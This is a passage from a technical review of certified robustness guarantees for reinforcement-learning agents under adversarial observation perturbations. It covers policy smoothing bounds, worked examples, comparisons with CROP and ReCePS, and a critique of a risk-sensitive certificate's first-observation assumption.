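$$\Pr(\text{success}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. With $p=0.9$ and $B=\sigma/2$, this is $\Phi(1.28-0.5)$, or about 0.78.

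| Undisturbed success | Budget $\sigma/2$ | Budget $\sigma$ | Budget $2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Against a particular agent, an attacker may do much more damage by waiting for a critical moment than by spending its whole budget at the first step, but never more than the formula allows. The proof doesn't imply otherwise, because each merger changes the worst-case task along with the attack.

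The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent or the environment works, so it also covers agents with memory. In the experiments, agents used several recent observations, and the adversary could alter each one only when it first arrived.

"Success" can mean reaching any chosen reward, so the formula also bounds the average reward. Suppose an agent can earn 0, 1 or 2, and earns at least 1 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.9. Its average reward is 1.89. Against an adversary with a budget of $\sigma/2$, the certified probabilities are 0.97 and 0.78, so the certified average is 1.75.

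### How useful the certificate is

Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes to estimate each agent's performance without an attack and certified its average reward with 95% confidence. On CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the noisy agents' guaranteed reward was higher at some attack budgets than the reward undefended agents earned under attack.

They also attacked the noisy agents, which did much better than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may be pessimistic for these tasks, or the attacks may have been weak. The attacker predicted the agent's behaviour by averaging over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single sample, so an attack that works on average may fail at any given step.

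The formula is tight because some task and agent attain it exactly, in a case where a single reading determines the whole outcome. In most tasks one reading matters less, so the guarantee is looser, and it becomes looser still as episodes get longer. In a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals, the certificate no longer guaranteed more than undefended agents earned under attack. The certificate must cover the case where one early perturbation ruins every later round, although in Pong each round is almost a fresh start.

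A guarantee based on a total budget also gives little protection against the usual per-step adversary. Suppose an adversary can shift each of ten readings by 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps. The total Euclidean length of its shifts can reach $0.1\sqrt{10{,}000}=10$. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with noise and no adversary, guaranteeing 78% success under attack would require noise with $\sigma=20$, which is 200 times the shift in each reading. Few agents could still succeed 90% of the time with that much noise.

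### Certificates for cautious objectives

Other certificates also rely on added noise. One in *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits how steeply the average reward can change as the perturbation grows, but its guarantee is looser. The slope of a success probability is at most about $0.4/\sigma$, so a budget of $\sigma/2$ could lower the probability by 0.2. In the example, this would guarantee at most 0.70 instead of 0.78. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) write in *ReCePS* that *CROP* covers only adversaries that don't react to what has happened.

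Mu and colleagues limit how much an attack can change the probabilities of whole episodes. They find the lowest average reward possible within that limit by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do reliably. They report higher guarantees than Kumar and colleagues for the same kind of budget, probably because their method makes better use of a limited number of test episodes. If the distribution of undisturbed rewards were known exactly, no certificate based on it alone could beat Kumar and colleagues' formula, because a task with a single reading can attain the formula's bound for every reward level at once.

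An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, extend Mu and colleagues' method to an objective that penalises risk:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta X}\bigr], \qquad \beta<0,$$

where $X$ is the total reward. An agent that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability averages 5. With $\beta=-0.2$, this objective values the gamble at only 2.8, while a certain reward of 5 is still worth 5.

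The adversary is described as having a budget for the whole episode, but the derivation assumes that it perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this captures long-term effects because an early error influences everything that follows. That argument alone doesn't rule out a more damaging attack spread over several steps. For Euclidean budgets like Kumar and colleagues', the adaptive lemma supplies the missing step. Merging the shifts doesn't change how often an attack makes an episode twice as likely, half as likely, and so on, and the certificate depends only on these frequencies. The result also holds if the budget limits the sum of the absolute shifts, since their Euclidean length is never greater than that sum.

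The assumption fails for some other budgets that the paper's general formulation includes. Suppose the fourth powers of the shifts can add up to at most 1. The adversary can then make one shift of size 1 or 10,000 shifts of size 0.1. Together, the small shifts have a Euclidean length of 10, so a certificate based on only the first observation may greatly underestimate the danger. Li and colleagues work out and test only the two cases for which the assumption is harmless.

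They call their description of the permitted attacks "provably tight" for Euclidean budgets. This claim concerns the mathematical approximation for the first observation. They don't measure how far the certificates are from the true worst case or compare their numbers with earlier certificates. Their experiments compare agents trained with different degrees of caution.

Moderate caution during training generally raised the guarantees, especially for large budgets, even when the final objective was the ordinary average. On a lunar landing task, the guarantees rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A machine maintenance task shows why this may be. The agent sees how worn a machine is and decides whether to repair it at a cost of 2 or risk a breakdown that costs 5. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make it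 miss a necessary repair. An agent that is too cautious wastes money repairing machines that are still in good condition.

### One certificate for several adversaries

Policy smoothing also covers joint adversaries if their combined perturbation stays within the certified budget. Suppose one adversary has a total budget of $0.3\sigma$ and another has $0.4\sigma$. If they alter separate readings, their combined budget is $0.5\sigma$, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time when undisturbed is still guaranteed to succeed at least 78% of the time. If they alter the same readings, the combined budget is $0.7\sigma$ and the guarantee falls to 72%. Sharing plans, signals or memories doesn't lower the guarantee further, because the theorem already allows for a single adversary that knows the whole history.

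The same reasoning applies to a team of agents if each adds independent noise to its own readings and $B$ limits the perturbations to all of them together. It also applies to temporally coupled attacks, since limiting how much a perturbation can change between steps only removes options from the adversary. It does not apply to an adversary that alters motor commands, because the noise protects only the observations.

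An adversary that learns between episodes must still stay within the budget, so the guarantee for a fixed policy holds in every episode, whatever the adversary has learned. If an agent chooses one of five policies before each episode, and each policy has a guarantee of 78%, the agent has at least a 78% chance of success in every episode. An agent needs a new certificate each time its network changes, which would mean another 10,000 test episodes in Kumar and colleagues' set-up. These guarantees don't limit policy regret, because a different policy might have earned much more.
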